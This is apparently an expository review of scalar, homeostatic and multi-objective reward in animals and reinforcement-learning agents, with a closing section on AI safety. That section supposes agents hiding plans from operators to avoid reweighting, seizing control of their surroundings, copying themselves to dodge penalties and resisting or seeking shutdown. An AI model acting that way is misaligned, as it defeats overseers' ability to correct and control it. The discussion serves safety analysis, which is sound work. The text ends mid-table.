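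An ordinary scalar model can represent this by making death the end of all further reward. A risk then reduces an option's value by the chance of death multiplied by the value of the future the animal would lose. If that future is worth 100 units of food, the open field is worth 10 − 4 = 6, the forest edge 6 − 2 = 4 and the burrow 0. If it is worth 400, they are worth −6, −2 and 0, and the animal stays in the burrow. Replacing the field and the edge each with an even chance of that option or the burrow halves their values without changing their order, so independence holds. An animal with a valuable future may appear to have a strict risk limit, but the limit would move if its prospects changed.

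If all rewards are penalties for hunger or pain, death ends the penalties, so an agent in lasting hunger would do best to die. Homeostatic reinforcement learning has this problem if drive counts as zero after death, because its agent minimizes total future drive. The modeler can fix this by assigning death a large, permanent drive, and the reward is still one number.

Two other kinds of limit come closer to what Hamidi and Deacon have in mind. An animal might put survival first and accept no extra danger for any amount of food or sex. Its preferences would satisfy independence but violate continuity, like other strict priorities. Real animals don't seem to be like this, since many species accept danger to reach mates.

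An animal might also have to keep an average low during its own life. For example, a grazing animal can tolerate a mildly poisonous plant if it doesn't eat too much in a week. A scalar reward can depend on the amount of poison in the animal's body, since that is part of its internal state. Bowling and colleagues recommend a similar solution for an agent that dislikes variable returns, whose best action depends on what it has already received.

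A budget that only has to hold on average across possible lives has odd consequences for an individual. In the blog post's main example, an agent that starts on the left can stay there, which changes neither reward, or move right, which gains one unit of the main reward and loses one unit of the limited one. An agent that starts on the right gains one unit of each. The limited reward must average at least zero. If 60 percent of agents start on the left, those agents should move two thirds of the time. If 75 percent do, they should move one third of the time, and if all of them do, they should never move. So an agent on the left should take more risk the more likely it was to have started on the right. That makes sense for someone managing a population, but an animal in danger is no safer because it could have started somewhere safe.

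An experimenter could test for an average budget by teaching an animal separate cues for the field and the edge, and then sometimes tossing a coin to decide whether it stays in the burrow instead. On days when a cue announces the toss in advance, an animal with a budget should switch from the edge to the field even if it is no hungrier, while an animal that values its future in the ordinary way should not. Hamidi and Deacon offer no evidence that animals do this. The monkeys that chose between gambles for juice seldom reversed their preferences in tests of the same form, though their lives were not at stake.

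### Does evolution have an objective?

Hamidi and Deacon also argue that evolution has no objective for a scalar to represent. Grass and grasshoppers live in different niches, and there is no fact about which is better. A lineage only has to be good enough to persist. They conclude that evolution produces no complete ordering of outcomes, so completeness, another of the five conditions, fails.

Completeness, however, is a condition on one agent's preferences. A grasshopper may be able to rank its own possible futures even if an outside observer can't rank grass against grasshoppers. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) distinguishes the five conditions from two assumptions that connect them to reward. Bowling and colleagues assume that a goal is a preference between gambles over histories, and that one policy is better than another if, from some point on, it leads to better histories.

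A pass-or-fail criterion also produces a complete ordering, in which all outcomes that pass are equally good and better than any that fail. A reward of 1 for surviving to reproduce and 0 for anything else represents this exactly. A threshold on the probability of survival, however, would violate independence, as the risk budget does. Suppose any chance above 90 percent is good enough and all lower chances are equally bad. A 95 percent chance of survival is then better than an 80 percent chance. But if each option also carries a separate 50 percent risk of death, the chances fall to 47.5 and 40 percent, and the preference disappears. The fact that organisms either survive or don't is not enough to establish such a threshold.

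Hamidi and Deacon describe evolution as having two engines, one that optimizes fitness and another that generates diversity. They are right that evolution involves more than optimizing fitness, since it also includes random drift and periods of relaxed selection. But if evolution has no purposes, as they also write, then it isn't an agent with goals, and Bowling and colleagues' conditions don't apply to it.

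The selection claim requires only that a single measure of reproductive success predicts which variants spread, but it has to be the right measure. Suppose a desert plant's seeds each leave 5 offspring if they sprout in a wet year and none if they sprout in a dry one, while dormant seeds survive either kind of year. Wet and dry years are equally common. If all the seeds sprout, they leave 2.5 offspring on average, but the first dry year wipes out the lineage. If half sprout, the lineage triples in a wet year and halves in a dry one, so it grows by 50 percent over the two. The variant that goes extinct has the higher average number of offspring, so the measure that predicts which variant lasts is the long-run growth rate, which is also a single number.

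Selection also does not have to increase any fixed quantity. A tree that grows taller than its neighbors gets more light and leaves more seeds, so taller trees spread. Once all the trees are tall, each gets about as much light as before but has used more energy to grow its trunk. The taller variant had the higher fitness at every stage, but the average tree may now leave fewer seeds.

A simulation can let rewards evolve without assuming that selection tunes them perfectly. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) reports that rewards for movement became smaller when food was sparser or changed location periodically, and that evolution stopped when food was too plentiful. Rewards for less important foods were also less stable than those for normal food. One likely reason is that selection can adjust a reward only to the extent that the reward affects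 births and deaths. If so, selection may set the value an animal places on food relative to water quite precisely, while the relative values of minor foods depend partly on chance.

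## Artificial agents with a separate learner for each drive

Singh and colleagues gave every agent a single reward. Other researchers have compared such monolithic agents, which have one reward and one set of values covering all their needs, with modular agents. A modular agent has a separate reward and separate values for each need, and combines the values when it chooses an action.

### One network against four

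Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, put both agents in the same grid world with four resources. Each resource was most plentiful at a different point and scarcer farther away. At every step the agent moved one square in one of four directions. Each of its four internal levels rose by the amount of the matching resource in the new square and fell by 0.004, so an agent at its set point of 5 that found nothing would run out in 1,250 steps. The resources never ran out. Agents started with every level at 0.5 and had one life of 30,000 steps, so they had to learn while their levels were falling.

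At each step the agent received 40 numbers giving its four internal levels and the amount of each of the four resources in each square of the three-by-three block around it. The monolithic agent fed these to a deep Q-network, a neural network that outputs a value for each possible action. The agent's reward was the reduction in the combined drive of homeostatic reinforcement learning, with exponents of 4 and 2.

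The modular agent had four smaller networks, one for each resource. Each network received all 40 numbers but was rewarded only for reducing the drive for its own resource. The agent added up the four networks' values for each direction and moved in the direction with the highest total. The modular and monolithic agents each had about 1.09 million adjustable weights. Dulberg and colleagues chose the discount factor that worked best for the monolithic agent, γ = 0.5, and used it for both.

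The agents moved at random at first, and the share of random moves then fell gradually to 1 percent. Dulberg and colleagues varied the length of this decline from 1 step to 10,000. The monolithic agent did better with a longer decline, while the modular agent did about equally well at every length. With a single step, the modular agent matched or beat the best monolithic agents. The researchers suggest that each module helps the others explore, because when the food module moves the agent toward food, the water module can learn about squares it would not have led the agent to.

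The modular agent also learned faster. When randomness declined over 5,000 steps, it was the first to hold all four internal levels steady, while the monolithic agent overshot its set points and took longer to settle. Halfway through, the researchers fixed one level at 20, far above anything the agents had experienced. The modular agent kept regulating the other three levels, but the monolithic agent lost control of them and did not clearly recover.

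The group's fuller follow-up study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), compared the designs in a variety of simulated environments, including some that changed over time. The modular agents again explored without being instructed to, coped better with change, and kept up better as the number of needs grew. Based on supporting analyses, the group attributed the last two advantages to the exploration and to a more efficient representation of the problem.

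### Different rewards as well as different designs

The agents that Dulberg and colleagues compared in 2022 differed in their drive formulas as well as their number of learners. The monolithic agent's drive is the square root of the summed fourth powers of the deviations, while each module's drive is the square of one deviation, so the modules' drives add up to a sum of squares. Dulberg and colleagues scored both agents on a third quantity, the plain sum of the deviations. They do not discuss this mismatch, but it follows from their formulas, and it can reverse which of two bodily states an agent should prefer.

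| Deviations of the four levels | Monolithic drive | Sum of the modules' drives | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 9.2 | 12 | 6 |

The monolithic agent should prefer the first state, but the modules' combined drive and the score both favor the second. In a case like this, a monolithic agent would score worse even if it learned perfectly.

The fixed-level test has a similar problem. A level of 20 is 15 above the set point, which alone gives the monolithic agent a drive of √(15⁴) = 225. Suppose another level is then 1 unit low and the agent corrects it. The drive falls from √50,626 to √50,625, so the reward is about 0.002. Without the fixed level, the same correction would have earned a reward of 1, which is what the matching module still receives. A perfect learner would keep regulating the other three levels, because a tiny reward favors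 the same actions as a large one. But a neural network constantly makes small errors, which can easily be larger than a difference of 0.002. The monolithic agent may therefore have failed because of the root in its drive formula rather than because it had only one learner.

The comparison lacks a third agent, a single network trained on the sum of the modules' rewards. If this agent performed as well as the modular agent, the modular agent's advantage would come from the reward. If it performed only as well as the old monolithic agent, the advantage would come from having separate learners.

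The same question applies to the 2023 study, whose monolithic agents pursued "a single aggregate measure of success." The comparison isolates the effect of the modular design only if that aggregate is the sum of what the modules pursue. If the agents kept the 2022 formulas, the monolithic agent's disadvantage would grow with the number of needs. When N needs are equally far from their set points, the monolithic agent's reward for a small correction to one need is 1/√N of the reward that need's module receives. That is half as much with four needs and a quarter as much with sixteen.

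Outside homeostasis, comparisons often change even more variables at once. *Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (2025) compares two ways of running a simulated recycling plant. In the first, one agent sorts material and another presses it into bales. In the second, a single agent does both jobs, with 22 possible actions and 29 inputs. The two specialists each have their own inputs, actions and rewards, so any of the three could cause a difference in performance.

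### Why separate learners can wait forever

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) had already worked out when adding separate values gives the right answer. In its design, each subagent has its own reward and reports a value for every action to an arbitrator, which picks the action with the highest total. This works better than letting each subagent recommend one action. Suppose the food learner values left, middle and right at 10, 9 and 0, and the water learner values them at 0, 9 and 10. The food learner would recommend left and the water learner would recommend right. The totals are 10, 18 and 10, so the arbitrator picks middle, which is nearly the best action for both.

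The totals are correct only if each subagent makes the right assumption about what happens next. In Q-learning, the usual method for deep Q-networks, a learner updates its value for an action toward

r + γ × (its value for the best next action)

In Q-learning, each module updates its values as if it alone will control the next step and will choose the action that is best for its own reward. In Sarsa, another standard method, each module instead uses its value for the next action that the agent actually takes.

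Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with an agent standing between two goals. Suppose module 1 earns 1 if the agent goes left, module 2 earns 1 if it goes right, and either move ends the task. Waiting earns nothing and leaves everything as it was. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

| Action | Module 1 | Module 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
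| Go left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait, if each module expects to control the next step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Wait, if the agent will in fact go left next | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Under Q-learning, module 1 values waiting as if the agent will go left next, and module 2 values it as if the agent will go right. The agent can't do both, but the total value of waiting, 2γ, counts both rewards. The agent waits whenever γ is above 0.5, and at the next step it faces the same values and waits again. Laroche and colleagues compare it to Buridan's ass, which can't choose between two equally good options, although this agent is stuck because it values waiting more than going either way.

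Sarsa removes the error. While the agent keeps waiting, each module updates its value for waiting toward 0.9 times that same value, because the agent's next action is also to wait. If every update corrects the whole error, the total falls from 1.8 to 1.62, then 1.46, and drops below 1 at the sixth update. The agent then moves. If it goes left, module 2 learns that waiting before a move to the left earns it no reward, the total for waiting settles at 0.9, and the agent has no reason to wait again.

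An animal can usually eat first and drink later, which makes the trap less likely but still possible. If the agent can go left, return and then go right, going left is worth 1 + γ² = 1.81, slightly more than the 1.8 for staying put. But Laroche and colleagues give an example in which the agent stands next to a wall, with three fruits each two moves away. Walking into the wall leaves the agent where it is and scores 3γ² = 2.43. Moving toward any fruit takes it farther from the other two and scores γ + 2γ³ = 2.36. The agent therefore keeps walking into the wall forever, although it could collect all three fruits.

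Russell and Zimdars report that subagents trained with Sarsa reach the best overall policy, while those trained with Q-learning do not. In a closely related result, Laroche and colleagues prove that if every module sees the full state and learns from the action with the highest total value across modules, then after every update the modules' values sum to those of a single Q-learner trained on the summed reward. The modular agent and the single Q-learner therefore make the same choices. Any advantage for the modular agent must come from a departure from these conditions, such as simpler inputs for each module or the way neural networks generalize.

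Dulberg and colleagues based their modular agent on Russell and Zimdars's design but trained its modules with Q-learning, which is open to the waiting error. Their discount factor (γ) of 0.5 may have prevented that error. Laroche and colleagues calculate that an agent with four moves can't get stuck at a γ of 0.5 or less in a maze where it can undo every move and no reward is negative. Dulberg and colleagues' rewards could be negative, so this limit may not apply to their agent. The comparison would be worth repeating with more farsighted agents, since at γ = 0.5 a reward ten steps away counts for only about a thousandth of its full value.

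### Smaller problems for each learner

Laroche and colleagues tested modular agents in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze with 76 positions, earning 1 point for each fruit it eats and losing 10 each time it touches one of two ghosts that wander at random. At the start, each of 75 positions has a 50% chance of holding a fruit. The player, fruits and ghosts can be arranged in about 10²⁸ ways, too many for an agent to store a value for each.

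The modular agent had one learner for each of the 75 possible fruits and one for each ghost. A fruit learner's input was only the player's position, which gave it 76 states. A ghost learner's input also included its ghost's position, which gave it 76² = 5,776 states. The ghost learners shared one table, so the whole agent had 75 × 76 + 5,776 = 11,476 states.

The average game offered 37.5 points. Two monolithic deep Q-networks stopped improving at around 20, while the better modular agents scored much higher. Scores also depended on the learning rule, as the waiting example suggests. Agents in which each module learned as if it would control the next step achieved the highest score at γ = 0.4 but did very badly at γ = 0.9. Agents whose modules learned from the agent's actual policy came close to that top score at γ = 0.9.

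A low discount factor avoids the trap but makes the agent shortsighted. A fruit ten moves away is worth about 0.0001 at γ = 0.4 and 0.35 at γ = 0.9. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, the shortsighted agent could no longer detect distant fruit. The agent with γ = 0.9, which learned from actual choices, scored higher even when its noise had 100 times the variance.

The false assumption that each module controls the agent did less harm when the modules learned about danger. A ghost learner trained on this assumption treats a nearby ghost as avoidable on the next step, so it lets the agent pass close by. A ghost learner that follows the agent's real policy has no information about the fruits that attract the agent, so its predictions of the agent's next move are less certain and it keeps the agent farther away. Laroche and colleagues got very good results by combining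 ghost learners that assume control with fruit learners that follow the real policy. The ghost learners could not trap the agent in place, because they only push it away from ghosts.

Each module in the 2022 homeostasis experiment received all 40 inputs, so a reduction in inputs cannot explain why the modules learned faster. In nature, such a reduction could matter a great deal. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* uses modular reinforcement learning to model how people act, because the work for a standard learner grows exponentially with the number of things it must keep track of.

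### When separate rewards add up, and when they do not

Pac-Boy has a scalar reward, so a player who eats a fruit and touches a ghost at the same moment receives 1 − 10 = −9. The agent uses separate learners to learn about that total faster. Splitting the total can help even when every learner sees the same inputs. If a move brings +3 in food and −3 in water, a single learner receives 0 and learns nothing about either effect, while separate learners learn both.

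*Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains an agent that practices skills before it has a task. The agent's reward is a sum of many terms, which makes the total fluctuate and makes it hard to tell which term caused a change. The method therefore learns a separate value function for each component of the environment and adds them up to get the total value, which makes training faster and steadier. Separate values can also make an agent easier to understand. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, uses them to explain why an agent preferred one action to another by showing how much more or less of each kind of reward it expected from the action it chose.

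These methods rely on the fact that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, which holds even when the rewards are nonlinear functions of the deficits. For example, suppose an animal lacks 10 units of food and 10 of water, and each module's drive is the square of its deficit. A site with 10 units of food reduces the total drive by 10² = 100, while a mixed site with 4 units of each reduces it by 2 × (10² − 6²) = 128. The modular agent correctly chooses the mixed site.

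Interactions between needs are harder to split among separate learners. In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, thirst lowers the reward for food, but Dulberg and colleagues' modules leave this interaction out. At a food deficit of 3, the food module receives a reward of 5 for a unit of food however thirsty the agent is. If thirst makes such an agent eat less, it is because the thirst module competes with the food module for control of the next move.

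Some goals, such as a strict priority for safety or the forager's risk budget, have no total reward to split among learners. Sometimes the designer also doesn't know how much each objective should count until after training. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a thesis, says that most designers weight the components of a reward and add them into one number before training. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, by contrast, the components stay separate, and the designer chooses among solutions on the Pareto front, the set of policies that can't do better on one objective without doing worse on another. An agent that gathers 10 food and no water, one that gathers 10 water and no food, and one that gathers 4 of each could all be on the front.

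Dulberg and colleagues' modular agent gave every need the same weight, measured all four in the same units and added the results, so it did not face unknown or changing priorities, which they offer as one reason to avoid a single reward. Of the four claims about animals, the training claim is false of this agent, because no single number trains it, but the common-scale claim is true. Its success therefore supports Vamplew and colleagues' view that separate rewards can help a learner. The modules' rewards add up to a scalar, however, so the agent's success does not support their stronger view that one reward could not have specified the task.

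Dulberg and colleagues suggest replacing simple addition with an arbitrator that learns to reweight the drives as circumstances change. If the arbitrator is a reinforcement learner, it also needs a reward. A reward that measures how well the whole agent is doing would be a scalar covering every need, so the agent would have separate rewards for the drives and a single reward for the arbitrator.

### Single-reward agents with bodies

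Researchers have continued to develop the monolithic design alongside the modular one. In their 2025 review of the theory, Yoshida and colleagues accept that separate learners seem to improve efficiency in complex environments, but the agents that Naoto Yoshida has built with other colleagues maximize one reward. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes one that combines information about the outside world, its limbs and its internal state. Its reward is the sum of a homeostatic reward and a penalty based on its sense of its own limbs.

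In that work, a simple reward for capturing food did not produce homeostatic behavior. The theory predicts this result because an agent that earns 1 for every item of food always has a reason to keep eating, while a homeostatic reward turns negative when the agent eats past the set point.

Single-reward agents can be slow to learn. In 2023, Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi tried to speed up learning by using the agent's internal state to switch softly between behaviors. This gives the agent some specialized parts without a separate reward for each. In 2024, they extended homeostatic reward to robot behavior. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies it to diet, again with one discounted sum of rewards.

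The agent in *CTCS-HRRL* also has a single learner, which must find and use two resources in an unknown space. Its designers contrast it with Dulberg and colleagues' modular agent and say they wanted to imitate one autonomous animal. But a modular agent also has only one body, so having a single body doesn't favor either design. These agents also don't show that one reward works better than separate rewards, because that would require testing both designs on the same task with the same total reward.

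Needs can also influence an agent without a learner of their own. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes a cost for departing from a safe internal range, with one factor, λ, setting how much it counts against the agent's task. It also lets the internal state control how random the agent's choices are. Suppose two actions have values of 2 and 1, and the agent chooses the better one with probability

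1 / (1 + e^(−1/τ))

where τ is called the temperature. At τ = 1 it takes the better action 73 percent of the time. A cautious agent could lower τ to 0.5 when its battery runs down, which raises this to 88 percent, while one that searches more widely in hard times could raise τ to 2, which reduces it to 62 percent. An observer would see the agent's choices change with its needs, although the values of the two actions had stayed the same.

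## What homeostatic and multiple drives offer for AI safety

An animal that has eaten enough stops eating, and an animal with several needs eventually turns from one to another. Some AI safety researchers want artificial agents to do both. One proposal is to give an agent targets that it can satisfy, and the other is to give it several objectives and keep them separate. Researchers often propose the two together, but a designer can adopt either one alone.

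### Having enough takes only one number

If a factory agent's reward is the number of paper clips it makes, another clip always increases the reward. If its reward is instead −(n − 100)², where n is the number of clips in a bin, then 99 clips score −1, 100 score 0 and 101 score −1. The agent has no reason to make a 101st clip, although its reward is still a scalar. Homeostatic reinforcement learning does the same for many needs at once, since its drive is one number that is lowest when every need is at its set point.

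| | One number | Separate numbers |
|---|---|---|
| More is always better | Clips made | Clips made; staples made |
| Enough is possible | Closeness to 100 clips | Closeness to 100 clips; closeness to 50 staples |

A single number can also make an agent balance its goals, as the drive formula does when it favors the foraging site with some food and some water. Keeping objectives separate does not limit how far an agent pursues them. An agent with separate, unlimited rewards for paper clips and staples has reason to make as many of both as it can.

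### The case for separate objectives

Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. To get more pebbles, it might learn to persuade people to help, quarry stone or build a company. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent enslaves humanity and uses up every resource to make paperclips. They mention two remedies from the safety literature. One is satisficing, which means aiming for a good enough result instead of the best one. The other is adding objectives such as safety or ethics.

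Satisficing doesn't require a vector reward, and adding a safety objective helps only if the agent combines it with the original goal in the right way. If each pebble adds 1 to the reward and an injury subtracts 100, the agent gains by injuring someone whenever this brings in more than 100 extra pebbles. If the penalty is raised to 1,000, the agent still gains when the injury brings in more than 1,000. To rule such trades out, the designer has to cap the total reward from pebbles below the injury penalty or give safety priority over pebbles.

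Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger argument, which is that a designer's mistaken priorities are easier to correct when the agent receives its objectives separately. People disagree about ethics and change their minds, so they are unlikely to specify a reward correctly on the first attempt. In a forum post about their paper, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley say the important difference is where the objectives are combined into one number. If the agent combines them itself, people can later change the rule for combining them without retraining it from scratch.

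For example, suppose a self-driving car can take a 20-minute route with a risk of 3 or a 25-minute route with a risk of 1. If the penalty is 1 point per minute and 2 points per unit of risk, the routes total 26 and 27 points, and the car takes the faster one. If it stored only these totals, it could report only that the faster route was better by 1 point. Keeping time and risk separate would let it report that it had saved 5 minutes by accepting 2 more units of risk. If its owner then raised the penalty for risk to 3 points per unit, the totals would become 29 and 28, and the car would immediately switch to the slower route.

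Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle of review in which the agent first learns a set of policies that covers every possible way of weighting its objectives. It then selects one policy and acts on it. An overseer reviews the result and can change the weighting, retrain the agent or add an objective. An agent that detects a conflict between its objectives could also request help. In one example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The control system could shut down safely if it can't reach a person, but if the parrot flew straight into the machinery, the system would have to decide on its own.

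Some priorities are also awkward to express as a scalar. Suppose a delivery robot should make as many deliveries as possible but finish the day with at least 20 percent of its battery. Its battery may cross that level several times, so Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley argue that something outside the agent would have to keep track and deliver the whole reward at the end of the day. The designer can avoid this by including the running totals in the agent's state and rewarding each change in the expected final score. But the designer then has to calculate that score, and the robot still has to relearn if the rule changes.

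They also acknowledge that multi-objective methods usually need more computation, and that the difference grows with the number of objectives. They add that the methods are less refined, and that the field makes up less than 1 percent of reinforcement learning research by their estimate. When they presented the approach in 2015, Richard Sutton replied that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem."

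Separate objectives make it easier for people to adjust an agent, but they don't give the agent a reason to allow it. Suppose an agent gives pebbles a weight of 1 and learns that its operators plan to reduce that weight to 0.1. The change would lead to worse results by the agent's current weights, so a capable agent might hide its plans or collect pebbles while it can. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers, and claim only that a multi-objective one would be more transparent.

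### The case for targets with an upper limit

In *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) argues for satiable targets. Most safety benchmarks reward agents for getting more of something. Animals, however, suffer from too much food as well as too little, so excess harms the objective they were pursuing. Pihlakas argues that a bounded objective lowers the stakes, which gives an agent less reason to take extreme actions. It should also weaken the effect of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

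Some goals, such as earning money, have no natural upper limit. For these, Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns, so that each further unit adds less than the last and the agent has reason to turn to something else. Safety goals should work as soft constraints. An agent can violate them slightly in exchange for progress on other goals, but the penalty becomes much larger as the violation grows.

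Pihlakas also argues for multiple objectives, on the grounds that food does not make up for a lack of water. A scalar reward can capture most of this. If the penalty is the sum of the squared deficits, an animal that is short 3 units each of food and water is as badly off as one that is short only water, by about 4.2 units, because 3² + 3² = 18 ≈ 4.2². Food can still make up for some thirst, but each further unit of thirst takes more food to offset. Only a rule that forbids any such trade-off would require more than a scalar.

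### Does an agent stop when it has enough?

An agent that has reached its target may still have reason to gain more control over the world. Suppose the clip agent's loss is (n − 100)² and people keep taking clips out and putting them back. The number of clips averages exactly 100, with a variance of 4. For any squared penalty,

average loss = (average level − target)² + variance

so the agent loses 4 points per step on average even though it meets its target on average. If it halves the variance, it gains 2 points per step. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would value this lasting improvement at 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200 points, and would pay up to that much to lock the bin or keep people out of the room.

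Rare accidents matter even more. A 1 percent chance at each step of finding the bin empty adds 0.01 × 100² = 100 points to the average loss by itself. An agent with a modest target could therefore have a strong reason to post guards.

The satiable target does limit what the agent can gain. Removing every fluctuation in the first example would save 4 points per step and no more, whereas there is no such limit for an agent that wants as many clips as possible. But 4 points per step may be plenty to motivate an agent that is patient and powerful. Several further assumptions could stop it:

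- A penalty-free band: suppose the agent loses nothing while the count is within 4 clips of the target, and beyond that loses the square of the excess. If the fluctuations follow a bell curve, its average loss falls from 4 to about 0.05, which leaves little to gain.
- Costly control: if guarding the bin costs 3 points per step and saves 2, the agent leaves the bin alone.
- Impatience: at a discount factor of 0.5, a lasting gain of 2 is worth only 4 points, so the agent won't begin a large project.
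- Lack of means: an agent that can only make clips or wait can't lock the door.

An agent's aversion to effort is a weak safeguard if the agent can get around it. The agent could copy its own program, delete the part that makes effort unpleasant, and leave the copy to guard the bin. It would have reason not to do so only if the copy's work harmed something else it cared about, or if the designer penalized it for everything the copy did.

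Satisficing has a similar gap. An agent that accepts any plan with an average loss below 5 would accept the unguarded bin, but it would just as readily accept a plan to fortify the factory. To rule out fortifying the factory, the designer has to specify how the agent chooses among acceptable plans, for example by taking the one that changes the least.

A satiable target doesn't settle whether an agent will accept being switched off either. If the designer counts no losses after shutdown, an agent that expects further losses would prefer to be off. If the designer keeps counting them, the agent has reason to stay on whenever it thinks the bin would do worse without it. The same choice determined whether dying was the best option for a hungry homeostatic agent.

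### Learning agents on homeostatic tasks

Pihlakas tested whether standard agents can learn to stop consuming a resource once they have enough. The agents moved around a grid with 25 open squares, which held food, water, dangerous tiles, predators or coins, depending on the task. The simplest homeostatic task penalized an agent for eating too little or too much, and another added the same rule for water.

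Pihlakas ran three reinforcement learning algorithms, known as DQN, PPO and A2C, each with three kinds of neural network. Every agent trained for about a million steps and then took 100 tests of 400 steps, and the whole procedure was repeated 100 times. The language model GPT-4o mini also took part. It learned only from the text of one earlier episode and had one trial per task. An agent that moved at random and a program with handwritten rules gave rough lower and upper limits. These are the average scores when the layout changed between episodes, with the best of the three networks for each algorithm:

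| Task | Random | DQN | PPO | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.9 | 19.9 | 9.5 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Eat and avoid dangerous tiles | −1.2 | 19.8 | 10.1 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| Keep food in range | −90.8 | −90.7 | −92.3 | −92.8 | 8.2 |
| Keep food and water in range | −181.8 | −182.1 | −184.5 | −185.5 | 16.1 |
| Eat without using up the food supply | 9.0 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

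DQN and GPT-4o mini were almost perfect when more food was always better, but no better than chance when they had to stop eating. A fixed layout helped only a little, and the best DQN agent still scored −72.9 on the food task. The handwritten rules did well in every row but the last, which shows that an agent could have done well. In the last row, the random agent wins because it takes a while to find the food, which spreads across the map in the meantime.

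The results are weaker evidence about scalar reward than they might seem. All the learning agents failed even with only one bodily need, so the number of objectives can't have been the main problem, and Pihlakas did not include an agent designed to learn from separate rewards. Dulberg and colleagues' single-reward agent did learn to hold four internal levels steady. GPT-4o mini scored −92.75 with one need and exactly twice that, −185.50, with two, which suggests it made the same mistake for each, though the total doesn't show whether it ate too much or too little.

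### Language models that keep going

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, removed the grid and asked GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small language models from 2024, to regulate levels by typing numbers. At each step the model saw the current level and replied with how much to consume. The level also moved up or down at random. Deviations within a certain range carried no penalty. Each model played ten rounds of 100 steps on each task.

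Both models mostly kept a single level near its target and waited when it was too high. When they had to regulate two independent levels, both sometimes pushed one far above its target of 100. In one round, GPT-4o mini began well, then raised its consumption of the second resource by about 5 units at a time, from 15 to 325. The level of that resource finished 10,978 above its target. In the published steps, the first level stayed within 10 units of its own target, so the model had not simply lost track of the task.

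Other failures were less dramatic. In another round, GPT-4o mini let the second level rise 48 units too high, waited for it to fall, then began raising it again. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose only 0 or 7 for part of one round, although it could have chosen any whole number.

A third test had no upper limit but offered diminishing returns. A model could divide 10 units per step between two resources, and each unit was worth less the more of that resource the model already had. Claude 3.5 Haiku started with a sensible mixture but put everything into the first resource from the eleventh step on, finishing with 1,076 units of the first and 154 of the second. GPT-4o mini favored the second resource in one round, finishing with 125 and 1,105, even though its instructions stated that balance was better.

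In these tests, the models received a separate reward for each objective, but this was not enough to make them balance their objectives. The tests differ from training on a vector reward, however, because they did not change the models' weights.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose say the failures resemble a runaway optimizer. They offer several explanations, including that the model falls back on maximizing when it is uncertain, and that it imitates itself by continuing the pattern of its recent answers. Steady increases of 5 look more like a model continuing a number sequence than one trying to maximize food, since a maximizer with an unlimited supply would have had no reason to start at 15. An experimenter could test this by deleting the models' earlier answers, which the task did not require, and showing only the current levels. If the escalation stopped, self-imitation would be the better explanation.

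The paper prints selected failures and gives no overall rates, so it is also unclear how often they happen. The two models are far weaker than those of 2026, and neither is a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before it answers. The tests show that a language model can state a bounded goal correctly and still overshoot it, but they can't show whether current models do this.

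### Several aims in the training of a language model

A third explanation concerns how developers train language models, which is commonly on human judgments of the models' answers. Developers want those answers to be both helpful and harmless. Pihlakas and Kuriakose report that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a linear weighting of helpfulness and harmlessness in a 2022 paper. Such a model has two objectives but a scalar reward, because the weighting combines the objectives into one number before the model learns from them. According to Pihlakas and Kuriakose, a second 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues, on training a model with a written set of principles, does not describe how the method combines different aims.

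Linear weighting allows a large gain on one objective to make up for a loss on another. Suppose one answer scores 9 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and a second scores 5 and 4. With equal weights, the totals are 10 and 9, so training favors the less safe answer. If the developer adds the square roots instead, the totals are 4 and about 4.2, and training favors the balanced answer. Pihlakas and Kuriakose recommend training with rewards like this, which grow more slowly as a score rises. The total is still a single number, so a developer could adopt the recommendation without switching to a vector reward.

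Linear weighting is a doubtful explanation for the failures in their tests. A model that had learned to trade objectives at a fixed rate should have neglected one of them from the start, but these models often balanced both for dozens of steps. Deciding how much imaginary food to eat is also very different from weighing the helpfulness of an answer. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one on the sum of the scores and one on the sum of their square roots, and then give both the same regulation tasks.

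How to combine rewards matters at least as much now as it did in 2022. Pihlakas and Kuriakose point out that reasoning models go through more reinforcement learning than earlier models did, which gives any flaw in the combined reward more opportunity to shape them.

### Addiction and the failure of proxies

Drives with set points can lead to overeating and addiction in animals, so animals are not reliable evidence that such drives are safe. Homeostatic reinforcement learning allows for one kind of error, since taste can wrongly predict what food will do for the body. Addiction could involve another error if a drug moves the set point.

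Suppose an animal's drive is the square of its deficit, and each dose of a drug reduces the deficit by 2 but raises the set point by 3 overnight.

| Day | Deficit before the dose | Deficit after the dose | Reward from the dose | Reward overnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
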